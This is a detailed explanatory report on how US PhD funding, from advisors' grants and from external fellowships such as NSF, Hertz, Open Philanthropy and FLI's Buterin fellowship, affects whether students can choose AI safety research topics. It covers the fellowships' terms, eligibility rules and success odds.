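# External PhD fellowships as a way to choose AI safety research

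## How PhD pay can decide the research topic, and the advice that follows

An external PhD fellowship is money that a doctoral student wins from a body outside the university, enough to pay for a living stipend and some or all of the tuition. Some fellowships support students across many sciences, such as the Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder, and the Hertz Fellowship, from a private foundation. A few are specifically for people who study risks from AI, such as the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, set up by a large philanthropic funder, and the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

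External fellowships matter to AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because of how American universities pay PhD students. A student typically spends five or six years under an advisor, the professor who supervises the thesis. The advisor often pays the student from research grants, which are tied to particular projects. Applicants who want to work on safety are therefore advised to win their own funding so that their advisor's grants don't determine their topic. This advice rests partly on a claim about accounting, which is easier to check than the rest.

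### Three kinds of pay

A research assistantship pays a student from an advisor's grant to work on that grant's project. A teaching assistantship pays a student from university funds to teach or grade. A fellowship supports the student's own study and research, and can come from the university or an outside funder.

The best data on how US PhD students are funded comes from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census of new research doctorate recipients by the NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). According to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 57.7% of 2024 recipients in computer and information sciences named a research assistantship or something similar as their main support, while only 14.9% named a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant.

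| Main source of support, 2024 doctorates | Computing, all | Computing, US citizens and permanent residents | Computing, temporary visa holders | Mathematics and statistics, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship or traineeship | 57.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 15.8% |
| Teaching assistantship | 15.9% | 10.4% | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | 14.9% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
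| Own resources | 7.5% | 14.8% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Employer or other | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |

Even 14.9% probably overstates the share of computing students funded mainly from outside the university, because NCSES counts NSF awards and universities' own fellowships in the same row. The research row is also slightly inflated, because it includes traineeships and internships.

Few students stay on one kind of pay throughout the PhD. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support* counts every source a person ever drew on, and by that count 85.1% of computing doctorate recipients had held a research assistantship, 77.0% had taught, and 57.0% had held a fellowship or scholarship. Only 14.9% lived mainly on fellowships or scholarships, which suggests that a fellowship usually covers part of the PhD and something else covers the rest. *Fellowship Applications* (2024),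 by a computational biology student at MIT, describes a common order in which the university pays everyone's tuition and stipend for the first year and the advisor pays after that. On that schedule, grant money arrives at about the time a student has to settle on a thesis topic.

Foreign students depend most heavily on grants. According to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*, temporary visa holders earned well over half of the 2,595 computing doctorates awarded in 2024. Nearly two thirds of the visa holders who reported their funding lived mainly on research assistantships or similar posts. They also have the fewest alternatives, since the NSF and Hertz fellowships are open only to US citizens and permanent residents.

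All these figures leave out students who quit and students still enrolled, because the NCSES survey covers only people who received a research doctorate that year. The median time from starting the doctoral programme to receiving the degree was 5.7 years, so the class of 2024 mostly began around 2018, well before the boom in language models brought new money into the field.

### From the grant to the topic

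Suppose a robotics professor wins a three-year federal grant to improve how robot hands grasp unfamiliar objects. The proposal sets out the project's aims and includes funding for two PhD students. The agency pays the university, which pays the students' stipends from the grant. One of the students would rather study whether language models hide their goals from the people who test them.

The university can't pay her for that work from the grasping grant. Section 200.405 of the federal *Cost Principles* (eCFR, as of July 2026) lets the university charge a grant only in proportion to the benefit the grant receives, and work on deception in language models doesn't benefit a project on robot hands. The professor also can't pay her from another federal grant that has money left over, because the same section forbids moving a cost from the grant it belongs to onto another to cover a shortfall.

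Under section 200.430, the university must also keep pay records that reasonably reflect what the person worked on, and a budget estimate made in advance isn't enough by itself. If the agency disallows a charge, section 200.410 requires the university to refund the money with interest. Auditors will rarely check how one student spends their time. Day to day, the stronger pressure probably comes from the professor, who promised results on grasping, has to report them, and wants the next grant. Because of both pressures, the student who takes the money works on grasping.

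This constraint is fairly loose, partly because the rules themselves allow some flexibility. Since teaching and research are "often inextricably intermingled" in universities, in the words of the eCFR, the rules don't require a precise breakdown of academic salaries. Fluctuations of a month or two don't matter if the split is reasonable over the longer term. Seminars, conferences and writing articles can all count as work on the award if they relate directly to it. When work serves two projects, the university divides the cost between them, and if the proportions can't be determined, it may use any reasonable basis that it documents. The rules also require universities and agencies to recognise that students are trainees as well as employees.

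The rules govern only which account pays for a person's working time, and section 200.405 contains nothing about thesis topics. A research assistantship is commonly a half-time appointment on paper, so in principle a student could meet its terms and write a thesis on something else in the remaining hours. In practice, most students want to use the paid work for their thesis, because doing two research projects at once is slow.

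The breadth of the grant matters more than any of this. A grant for robot grasping leaves little room for safety research, but one for reliable machine learning might cover a thesis on how models fail on adversarial examples (deliberately misleading inputs), which many safety researchers would consider part of their field. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out in *AI safety technical research* that much useful academic work isn't labelled as safety, including work on adversarial examples and interpretability (the study of why AI systems do what they do). For a student interested in such areas, the question is whether the advisor's existing grants already cover them. An advisor with several grants can also move a student to the one that fits best.

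Gift money has even fewer restrictions. Companies and donors sometimes give a laboratory money without specifying a project, and the federal cost rules don't apply because the gift isn't a federal award. But the professor decides how to spend it, so a gift helps a student who wants to work on safety only if the advisor also wants a safety project.

Teaching pay isn't tied to a research project, but teaching takes time. 80,000 Hours warns in *Machine Learning PhDs* (2017) that some departments require so much teaching that it cuts into research. In mathematics and statistics, 63.1% of new doctorates supported themselves mainly by teaching, so grant funding can hardly be the usual reason for a student's choice of thesis topic in those fields. It is a much more plausible reason in computing.

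Section 200.401 exempts federal fellowships, scholarships and traineeships from the cost principles, so no one has to show that a fellow's time benefited a particular grant. Any conditions on the fellow come from the award's terms and the university.

In Britain, much PhD funding comes as studentships, which universities often award from block grants for doctoral training. In those cases, the funding need not involve a professor's project grant. But British applicants usually commit to a topic earlier than American ones. Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, explains that they are expected to contact a faculty member before applying, agree on a topic and write a two- or three-page proposal. In Germany and the Netherlands, many PhD candidates are employees whom a university hires for an advertised project. The job description fixes the topic, so applicants choose their topic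 when they choose which job to apply for.

### What the published guides advise

The American case makes the argument for outside money look straightforward. If a fellowship pays the stipend instead of a grant, the student no longer has to spend time on the grant's project. Published guides for aspiring safety researchers emphasize this argument less than one might expect.

The nearest thing to it is a single remark in *Machine Learning PhDs*, a 2017 review by 80,000 Hours. The review tells applicants to look for an adviser with guaranteed funding for the whole PhD. Alternatively, it says, fellowships such as those from the NSF and from NSERC, Canada's science funding council, "can allow you to work with advisers who have less funding". This remark is about which professors a student can afford to work for, and it doesn't promise a free choice of topic. Elsewhere, the review lists the freedom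 to choose what to work on as an attraction of machine learning PhDs, with or without a fellowship, and separately advises applicants to find an adviser whose research interests match their own.

The weaker claim may still be more useful. A professor with no grant money can't take on a student who needs a salary, however well their interests match. If a department's only safety researcher is a new assistant professor, a fellowship could decide whether a student works on safety at all, by letting them choose that advisor. The MIT student's account in *Fellowship Applications* fits this. Once the student had a couple of fellowships, conversations with potential advisors shifted from whether they had funding to which topics they were thinking about. This is one person's experience in computational biology, and it covers the weeks before joining a group, not what happens when student and advisor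 disagree in the third year.

In its newer review, *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours warns that it is easy to become "tied down to a PhD topic you're not confident in". It advises readers to favour a PhD that lets them work on something that seems useful for safety, and to ask a supervisor's current or former students frank questions. The PhD section doesn't tell readers to win a fellowship to keep their choice of topic. Elsewhere, the review suggests that people who still need research experience before applying for PhDs could apply for money available to students who want to work on AI safety, then tell professors they have it, as one way to get a busy professor's attention. Another 80,000 Hours profile, *AI safety researcher career review*, mentions that people can get funding for a PhD programme when it argues that the field is shorter of people than of money.

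The phrase about being tied down has little to do with pay. It can be traced to Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which uses almost the same words. 80,000 Hours thanks him for the guide and for his help. He means that the university has few other desirable topics to switch to, and he adds that wanting to switch is quite common. A student in that position needs a bigger department or one with different people. A fellowship helps only if the student can take it to such a department or wins it before choosing where to go.

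Rogers-Smith also reproduces a list of career paths by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whose advice many of these guides borrow. Shah says that the people who choose and lead research projects mostly have PhDs, probably because a PhD teaches research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. The list covers who needs a PhD but not who should pay for it.

In a 2020 guide, Adam Gleave, who now runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, advises applicants to care more about the quality of a programme than about the chance to pursue topics they think important. Part of his reasoning is that only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI research. He argues that a student who goes to a lesser university for one good professor is committing to a subject in advance, and people very often change their minds once they know the field better. He also thinks most advisors will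 let a student work on safety at least part-time, especially later in the PhD, and recommends checking this before joining. If he is right about most advisors, the grant restricts the student's research less than the accounting suggests, though part-time work on safety is still much less than a thesis on it.

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan go further in a later post, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They write that a PhD student with a hands-off advisor can work on "pretty much any research topic", and they describe funding for three to five years as basically guaranteed. They want applicants to ask how interested a supervisor is in AI safety and how much flexibility students have to choose their own projects. They also think it is fine to spend the first year or two on other people's ideas, including projects unrelated to safety, and move towards independent work after that.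 The post doesn't mention external fellowships, but Gleave had one himself. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of him, an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded his PhD at Berkeley, under Stuart Russell and within the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Because he had both outside money and a sympathetic advisor, we can't tell from his good experience which of the two gave him his freedom.

Andrew Critch's *Deliberate Grad School* (2015) offers another way around the problem. Critch, who did his PhD in mathematics, recommends finding a flexible programme in mathematics, statistics, philosophy or theoretical computer science. If the thesis can't be about safety, he suggests choosing a related, more popular topic for the connections it brings, and learning about safety in the spare time that such a programme allows. He used his own spare time to help found the Center for Applied Rationality,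 a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. He doesn't discuss fellowships or pay, but he does recommend teaching as practice in winning over an audience that didn't come to hear about your research. His plan suits mathematics, where most students are already paid to teach. A computing student whose stipend comes from a grant with milestones may have much less spare time.

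## What the NSF and Hertz fellowships pay for and permit

An outside fellowship's length and conditions determine how far it can free a student from an advisor's grants. The two general fellowships, NSF and Hertz, differ a lot on both. The NSF fellowship pays for three years and went to about 2,500 people in 2026. The Hertz Fellowship can pay for five years but went to only 19 people that year.

### Three years of NSF pay in a five-year PhD

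Under the rules for its 2027 competition, NSF pays each fellow a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years (NSF, 2026). It also pays the university $16,000 a year in place of tuition and fees, and the university must cover anything it would normally charge above that. Fellows owe no service in return, and NSF claims no rights to what they invent or write. The stated aim is to give fellows "freedom to pursue their own research ideas".

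The NSF fellowship's three paid years fall within a five-year period. Fellows can use tenure or reserve status only for whole years. They receive the NSF stipend in a tenure year, but in a reserve year they remain fellows and need pay from another source.

Suppose the student from the robotics laboratory, who would rather study whether language models hide their goals, wins the fellowship as an undergraduate, starts her PhD in autumn 2027 and finishes in five years. Her department pays all its first-year students, so she puts the fellowship on reserve for that year. Her university charges $40,000 a year in tuition and fees.

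| Year of PhD | Status | Who pays the stipend | Who bears the $40,000 in tuition and fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve | Department | Department |
| 2 | Tenure | NSF, $37,000 | NSF $16,000, university $24,000 |
| 3 | Tenure | NSF, $37,000 | NSF $16,000, university $24,000 |
| 4 | Tenure | NSF, $37,000 | NSF $16,000, university $24,000 |
| 5 | Reserve | Advisor's grant or teaching | Advisor's grant or university |

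NSF spends $159,000 on her, of which she receives $111,000 and the university $48,000. The university covers another $72,000 in tuition over the three tenure years. In the fifth year, the fellowship no longer pays her, so if her thesis still doesn't fit the grasping grant, she has to teach or find someone else to pay her. A sixth year, which many computing students need, would fall outside the fellowship period.

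She can't fill the gap with another individual federal fellowship, though private fellowships are allowed. According to NSF's *GRFP Webinar* (2026), the federal restriction applies even in reserve years and covers the Defense Department's graduate fellowships and the Fulbright Program, among others.

She has some control over when the gap comes. New fellows submit a plan for all five years, but under NSF's *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Administrative Guide* (2024) the plan isn't binding, and they declare their status each spring for the year ahead. Once a fellowship year has begun, they can't switch it between tenure and reserve. She could work on grasping in her second year, while she is still learning how to do research, and save the NSF money for years three to five, when she writes the thesis. That schedule suits someone who expects to disagree with her advisor about the topic.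 But the fellowship ends when she graduates, according to the University of Maryland's *NSF GRFP Fellows on Tenure at UMD*, and she would lose any months of stipend she hadn't used by then.

### Keeping the fellowship apart from the grant

In a tenure year, the student may be unable to take grant pay. Under Georgia Tech's *2026 NSF GRFP Administrative Guide* (2026), a fellow can't hold a research or teaching assistantship that year. To hold one, she must either declare a reserve year in advance or permanently forfeit the stipend for the months she holds it. She may do up to ten hours a week of other paid work if it is unrelated to her research and isn't a service to the university, such as grading. She doesn't lose pay by giving up the assistantship, because Georgia Tech pays the difference if her department's standard stipend is higher than NSF's.

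Other universities are less strict. The University of Maryland may let a fellow hold a ten-hour research or teaching assistantship in a tenure year if it serves her education and her advisor confirms that it won't slow her degree. A research assistantship would commit part of her week to her advisor's project.

According to NSF, a fellow may add a non-federal stipend to the fellowship if the university agrees, but must forfeit the NSF stipend if she accepts another one from federal funds, such as a research award. The grasping grant is federal, so the robotics student can't draw stipends from the grant and the fellowship at the same time.

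The advisor keeps a formal role throughout the fellowship, but the rules don't give the advisor a veto over the topic. Fellows report on their work every year, and NSF requires the advisor or a programme administrator to verify that they are making satisfactory progress.

### Which topics NSF will fund

Applicants submit a two-page research plan, and later major changes in scope need NSF's approval. In its 2024 guide, NSF defined a major change in scope as a change in the major field of study. These fields are as broad as "Computer and Information Sciences and Engineering", so a switch from robot grasping to deception in language models would stay within one. NSF has since replaced that guide, but Georgia Tech, which follows the new one, describes a similar arrangement in which fellows must stay in their major field for the first year and may change it afterwards. The change requests that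 NSF listed for new fellows in April 2026 were for a new university, field or status, but not for a new thesis topic.

Technical safety research fits easily into the eligible fields. NSF lists artificial intelligence as a subfield of all ten major fields, from chemistry to the social sciences. Under computing, it also lists machine learning, natural language processing, formal methods and computer security. It has no subfield for AI safety, so a safety applicant has to persuade reviewers who specialize in one of these broader areas.

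AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions could control AI, is in a much worse position. In August 2026, NSF dropped eight social science subfields from the competition. They include political science, public policy, international relations and science policy, which are the obvious fields for a governance PhD. The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) objected that NSF had given no justification in the new rules. NSF's *Additional FAQ* attributes the change to a routine review that reflects the scientific landscape and the agency's priorities. *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), treats the cuts as further evidence that the Trump administration means to close NSF's social science directorate.

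Economics, sociology, science and technology studies, and decision making and risk analysis are still eligible. A governance student could apply in one of these fields, but she would then have to enrol in a matching degree programme. The fellowship's rules would therefore influence her choice of discipline, much as a grant influences the choice of topic.

Even in an eligible field, research can be ineligible because of its purpose. NSF accepts research whose results could inform science and technology policy, but not research with the "expressed intent to influence, advocate for, or effect specific policies". A thesis that measures how often AI companies keep their published safety commitments would probably qualify, but one meant to win support for a law licensing AI developers would not. Much governance research falls between these, since people often study a policy because they want governments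 to adopt it. In the 2026 competition, NSF staff used the research plan to judge whether the research was eligible and didn't screen the personal statement, so governance applicants should word the plan with particular care. NSF returns hundreds of ineligible applications without review each year, for all reasons combined.

### Who can apply, and the odds

Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply. Final-year undergraduates, and graduates who have never enrolled in a graduate degree, can apply every year until they enrol in one. Graduate students can apply only once, in the first year of their first graduate programme, so someone who already has a master's degree cannot apply.

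Second-year students are also ineligible. They had been able to apply for decades until NSF changed the rule for the 2026 competition, according to *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* (2026), a *Nature* article published in *Scientific American*. The change particularly hurts safety students. A student whose department pays for her first year may not discover until her second that her advisor's grant doesn't cover the work she wants to do, and by then she can't apply. The same goes for anyone who becomes interested in AI safety after starting a PhD.

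NSF usually makes about 2,000 awards a year, but in April 2025 it made only 1,000. Some months later it added 500, mostly in fields that the Trump administration favours, such as AI and quantum science. Those 500 people probably heard too late to use the award in choosing a department. In April 2026, NSF (2026) announced a record 2,500 awards from nearly 14,000 applicants. *Nature* counted 2,599, perhaps because NSF made extra offers, expecting some people to decline.

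NSF expects to make 1,500 awards for 2027 if it has the funds. That estimate is shaky because the White House has changed its position on the programme. It asked for deep cuts in its budget requests for 2026 and 2027, then proposed an expansion in July 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*).

| Competition | Awards | Applicants | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
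| NSF 2025, first round | 1,000 | 14,000 (assumed) | 7%, or 1 in 14 |
| NSF 2025, with later additions | 1,500 | 14,000 (assumed) | 11%, or 1 in 9 |
| NSF 2026, NSF's count | 2,500 | nearly 14,000 | 18%, or 1 in 6 |
| NSF 2026, *Nature*'s count | 2,599 | nearly 14,000 | 19%, or 1 in 5 |
| NSF 2027, expected | 1,500 | 14,000 (assumed) | 11%, or 1 in 9 |
| Hertz 2026 | 19 | more than 1,450 | 1.3%, or 1 in 76 |

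The assumed figures are rough. Second-year students could still apply in 2025, which may have made the applicant pool larger, and the loss of several fields may make it smaller in 2027. Still, the odds in 2027 will be worse than in 2026 unless the number of applicants falls by about 40%.

These averages cover every science, and the odds in AI may differ. *Nature* counted 103 awards in AI or machine learning for 2026, 17% more than the year before, according to Scientific American. But the total number of awards rose by 73%, so the share going to AI and machine learning fell from about 6% to 4%. If it stays at 4%, there will be about 60 such awards in 2027. Only some of those would go to people who work on safety, though a few more safety researchers may win under labels such as natural language processing or computer security.

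### The Hertz Fellowship

The Hertz Foundation promises independence from advisors' grants more explicitly than NSF does. In *The Hertz Fellowship*, it says the award lets fellows secure their top choice of advisor and "explore ideas outside the constraints of an advisor's grants". This is promotional copy and includes no data on what fellows went on to study. But Hertz's terms fit the claim better than NSF's do, mainly because the money can last for the whole PhD.

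The Hertz Foundation's *Compensation & Benefits* gives the current stipend as $38,000 for nine months, plus the full equivalent of tuition, renewable each year for up to five years. Fellows with dependent children get another $5,000 a year. The foundation values the package at up to $250,000, but five years of stipends come to $190,000, which would leave only $12,000 a year for tuition, much less than many private universities charge. Perhaps the universities forgo part of the tuition or the $250,000 figure is out of date.

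The stipend doesn't cover the summer, when the foundation encourages fellows to take internships or do research beyond their thesis project. Summer could be a good time for a safety student to work at an AI company or a safety nonprofit. A fellow who would rather stay on campus and work on her thesis needs summer pay from elsewhere, most obviously her advisor's grant.

Hertz asks for less commitment to a topic than NSF does. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants don't submit a research proposal because the fellowship funds a person and not a project. They can still describe the interests they plan to pursue. Fellows can also move to another participating university at any time, whereas NSF fellows have to complete a year first. The foundation has agreements with more than 50 American universities, including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford,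 and winners can ask it to add another.

Hertz's citizenship rules are similar to NSF's, and students must likewise apply before graduate school or in their first year. The foundation makes exceptions for older students but has made only two in the past ten years. The Hertz Foundation's *Who can apply* requires the PhD to be in the applied physical and biological sciences, mathematics or engineering. Computer science qualifies in practice, since the 2026 fellows include computer scientists, but a political science PhD on governance would not.

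Applicants must also intend to work on "major, near-term problems facing society", and it is up to them to argue that their field qualifies. This would be easy for someone who studies how today's language models deceive their testers, but harder for someone who works on the mathematics of hypothetical future agents.

Hertz fellows make a moral commitment to make their skills available to the country in a national emergency. Some applicants may dislike this, especially if they worry about military uses of AI, but the commitment isn't binding. The foundation has no definition of a national emergency and leaves fellows to judge for themselves when to act.

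The main obstacle to getting a Hertz fellowship is the low chance of winning. More than 1,450 people applied for 2026, and 54 became finalists, according to the Hertz Foundation's *54 Finalists Named for the 2026 Hertz Fellowships* (2026). Nineteen of the finalists won. Case Western Reserve University offers the other finalists the same financial benefits if they do their PhD there, under an agreement described in the Hertz Foundation's *2027 Hertz Fellowship Application Now Open* (2026). That helps a safety student only if the university has a suitable advisor.

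The Hertz Foundation (2026) published profiles of the 19 winners. One winner's field is artificial intelligence, and his goal is to build machines that learn and reason more like people. None of the profiles mentions research on risks from AI. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, are former fellows, as the foundation often points out, but they held the fellowship years before they founded the company, so we can learn little from their careers about whether the fellowship helps a student write a thesis on safety.

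A student who wins both fellowships can combine them, since Hertz money isn't federal. In the foundation's example, a fellow with a three-year NSF award gets a $9,000 supplement from Hertz in each NSF year. In the years when Hertz pays, she gets full tuition and a higher stipend of $44,000 for nine months. Over five years, she receives $226,000 in stipends, compared with $190,000 from Hertz alone and $111,000 from NSF alone. More importantly for her choice of topic, Hertz would cover the two reserve years, so she wouldn't need a research assistantship in any academic year of a five-year PhD. One of the 19 winners in 2026, an astronomy student at Harvard, already had an NSF fellowship.

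## What the AI safety fellowships offer and require

The NSF and Hertz fellowships exclude most foreign students and nearly everyone past the first year of a PhD. Fellowships for AI safety research have accepted both groups. Their funders expect an interest in safety, and some also set conditions about the advisor or where fellows work afterwards. The two best-known safety fellowships, from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), aren't taking applications as of December 2026.

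### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy chose its first fellows in 2018 and apparently its last in 2022. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) offered the 2022 class up to five years of support, with possible renewal after that. Each year, a fellow would get a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students who already had funding could also apply.

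Fellows in the Open Phil AI Fellowship could work on almost anything in AI. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), it was open to students interested in any AI research topic, and Open Philanthropy selected them partly for their interest in making good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy's description of the 2022 class includes Daniel Kunin, who used ideas from physics to model how neural networks learn, a topic many people wouldn't call safety research. The class also included Erik Jenner, who wanted to find ways of aligning AI with human values that would still work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

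The fellowship was hard to win. The number of applicants roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021, but there were never more than 11 places. The 2021 figures below come from *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a page by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy lists only four fellows and $1.0 million for that year, perhaps because one of the five dropped out.

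| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Average chance | Total over five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | under 4% | $1.245 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | under 5% | $2.325 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | under 3% | $2.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 5 | more than 397 | about 1.3% | $1.3 million | Good Ventures |
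| 2022 | 11 | no figure | no figure | $1.84 million | Open Philanthropy |

The 2022 total is low for 11 people, probably in part because FLI paid half the cost of funding five of them. Open Philanthropy didn't mention ending the programme when it announced that class, and its reason for ending it is unclear.

The 2022 class also included Adam Gleave, who is optimistic in his guides about how much freedom advisors allow. He won the fellowship in the fifth year of his PhD, so it can explain little of the freedom he had before then. This makes it more likely that his advisor and research group mattered more than the money.

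### What Coefficient Giving offers students now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still pays for some PhDs through a broader programme for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. *Career development and transition funding*, which describes the programme, includes among its examples of suitable applicants a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a PhD in machine learning to help make advanced AI safer.

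The programme has no annual class of fellows, standard stipend or deadline. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement, each up to 250 words, and a rough budget. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks. People in any country can apply, even before they know which university will admit them.

Coefficient Giving wants to fund people only where its money makes a difference, but it considers people who already have funding if that funding comes with significant restrictions, such as teaching requirements or limits on a graduate student's research focus. The student in the robotics laboratory could therefore apply even in her third year, while her advisor's grant is paying her full stipend, on the grounds that the grant limits her to research on robot hands.

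The support is hard to plan around. Coefficient Giving doesn't commit to a particular number of years and publishes no success rate. It may turn down promising people who have equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report any other income, and the funder may then change the size or length of the grant. A student who wins an NSF fellowship in her second application season might have her grant reduced.

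The programme also suits students of AI governance, and NSF has dropped several of the obvious fields for that work. Cecil Abungu, a past recipient whom Coefficient Giving features, won a grant in late 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge on law and AI. He says without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree.

### Which research the Buterin fellowship covers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) named its PhD fellowship after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and chose the first class in 2022. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and includes a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. Fellows at universities in the US, Britain and Canada also get a stipend of $40,000 a year. FLI adjusted the stipend to local conditions for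 fellows at universities elsewhere, at least under its 2023 call, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*.

FLI lists 17 fellows, eight from 2022 and two or three from each year since. Six did or are doing their PhDs in Europe. FLI doesn't say how many people applied. One of its reviewers writes in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* that most of the applications they read were outstanding, so FLI must have turned down many strong applicants.

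Fellows must work on what FLI calls AI existential safety research. FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Research qualifies if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and what research could reduce the risk. Technical research also qualifies if its success could help humanity reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

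FLI's examples of eligible research include how to give AI systems objectives that don't reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and how to protect advanced AI from cyberattacks. Interpretability research qualifies only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations unlike those it has encountered.

By default, FLI's fellowship doesn't cover work to prevent smaller harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, though FLI considers this work valuable. Nor does it cover, by default, work that makes AI systems generally more capable. A student can still propose such work as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, so the argument for a project matters as much as its subject. The robotics student's study of whether language models hide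 their goals would fit easily, but the same experiments might not if she presented them as a way to stop customer-service chatbots from misleading shoppers.

FLI seems to interpret the definition broadly. Its list of the programme's results includes papers on political bias in language models and on how countries moderate online content. These papers came from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now a professor in Toronto.

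Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a grant database's copy of the 2025 call, lists the application rules. Applicants had to write a research statement of up to three pages that gave a technical specification of the proposed research and argued that it would reduce existential risk. Students already in a PhD also had to explain either why no existing funding allowed the work or how the fellowship would let them switch to it. Fellows send a progress report of about one page each summer and are expected to attend annual workshops.

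These rules leave a committed safety student with plenty of choice within the field. They are worse for someone who later loses interest in existential risk, because the student must keep working on it to keep the funding. An NSF fellow, by contrast, can switch from safety to another problem in computing and keep the stipend.

### The advisor's promise

A Buterin fellow's advisor must also confirm to FLI that they will support the student's work on AI existential safety, according to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*. If a student has several advisors, all of them must confirm, and if a student changes advisor, the new one must confirm before the fellowship can continue. First-year students, who may not have settled on an advisor yet, need only one professor willing to support them. The requirement is more formal for FLI's postdoctoral fellowship, where the mentor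 must commit in writing, according to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

The fellowship therefore replaces the advisor's money, but the student still needs the advisor's consent. The robotics professor may be happy to agree, since the laboratory would gain a student without having to pay her from the grant. If the professor refuses, the student has to find another advisor before she can have the money. NSF doesn't ask advisors for such a promise.

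People in the field have argued online about whether this condition defeats the purpose of the fellowship. One critic called it reasonable and even necessary, but still a major problem, because professors have an incentive to promise support dishonestly when the promise brings in money for a student. The critic knew, at least slightly, roughly a dozen of the professors on FLI's list of those interested in existential safety, and guessed that only one or two would gladly support a student doing truly exploratory research, but admitted the guess could be wrong. The critic also objected to the technical specification, because nobody can specify an approach that no one has thought of yet.

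Others in the exchange were more optimistic. One replied that guaranteed funding, such as the Buterin fellowship, reduces the pressure that might otherwise steer exploratory research, and that an advisor's interests are reasonably close to the student's because universities judge professors partly by how well their students do. A grantmaker doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would work better for young researchers who lack mentors, useful feedback or access to strong models. Another participant thought people who want to escape academic incentives would do better not to start a PhD.

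The two sides disagree largely because they have different kinds of research in mind. The critic was thinking of people who look for entirely new approaches to the central problems of alignment and may have nothing to publish for years. An advisor can sincerely promise to support safety research and still push such a student towards something publishable. The condition should do much less harm to someone who runs experiments on language models, since that work produces the papers an advisor wants anyway. But the critic is right that the promise is easy for a professor to make, so it is weak evidence of how the professor will behave in the student's third year.

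### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

The most unusual condition applies after the PhD. Buterin fellows must agree to donate half of their gross pay if they join certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but the list isn't exhaustive. Jobs on safety teams count too. The money goes to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI.

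Suppose a fellow finishes her PhD and immediately joins the safety team at one of these companies for $400,000 a year. She would donate $200,000 in her first year, as much as she had received in stipends over the five years of the fellowship. If FLI also paid $40,000 a year for her tuition and perhaps $10,000 in total for research costs, her fellowship cost $410,000. Her donations would pass that amount shortly after the end of her second year in the job.

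Even this comparison overstates the fellowship's value, because most computing students would have received a stipend from a grant or from teaching without it. The fellow mainly gained the freedom to choose a safety topic, and the pledge could make that freedom very expensive. She would still have $200,000 a year before tax, though, and in the US she could usually deduct most of the donations. Someone who already planned to give a large share of a high salary to charity would lose less, and a fellow who became a professor or joined a nonprofit would pay nothing.

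The pledge applies to jobs taken within two years after the fellowship, but it sets no end date for the donations. Read literally, it would require the fellow to give half her pay for as long as she stayed in the job, which comes to $1 million after five years on the same salary. If she waited 25 months before taking the same job, she would owe nothing. FLI may have meant the donations to stop two years after the fellowship, in which case she would give at most $400,000. Any future fellow should ask FLI when the donations end before signing.

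The pledge includes half of any stock options or bonuses, which could be awkward at a private company whose shares a fellow can't yet sell. The pledge also doesn't specify who decides whether a company has started pushing for strong regulation, or what happens to a fellow who breaks the agreement.

FLI's stated reason is that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". FLI also considers it a net negative for humanity when a Buterin fellow goes to work for one of these companies, even on safety. Fellows only have to confirm that they are aware of this assessment, so someone who disagrees can sign honestly, but the donation rule still applies to them.

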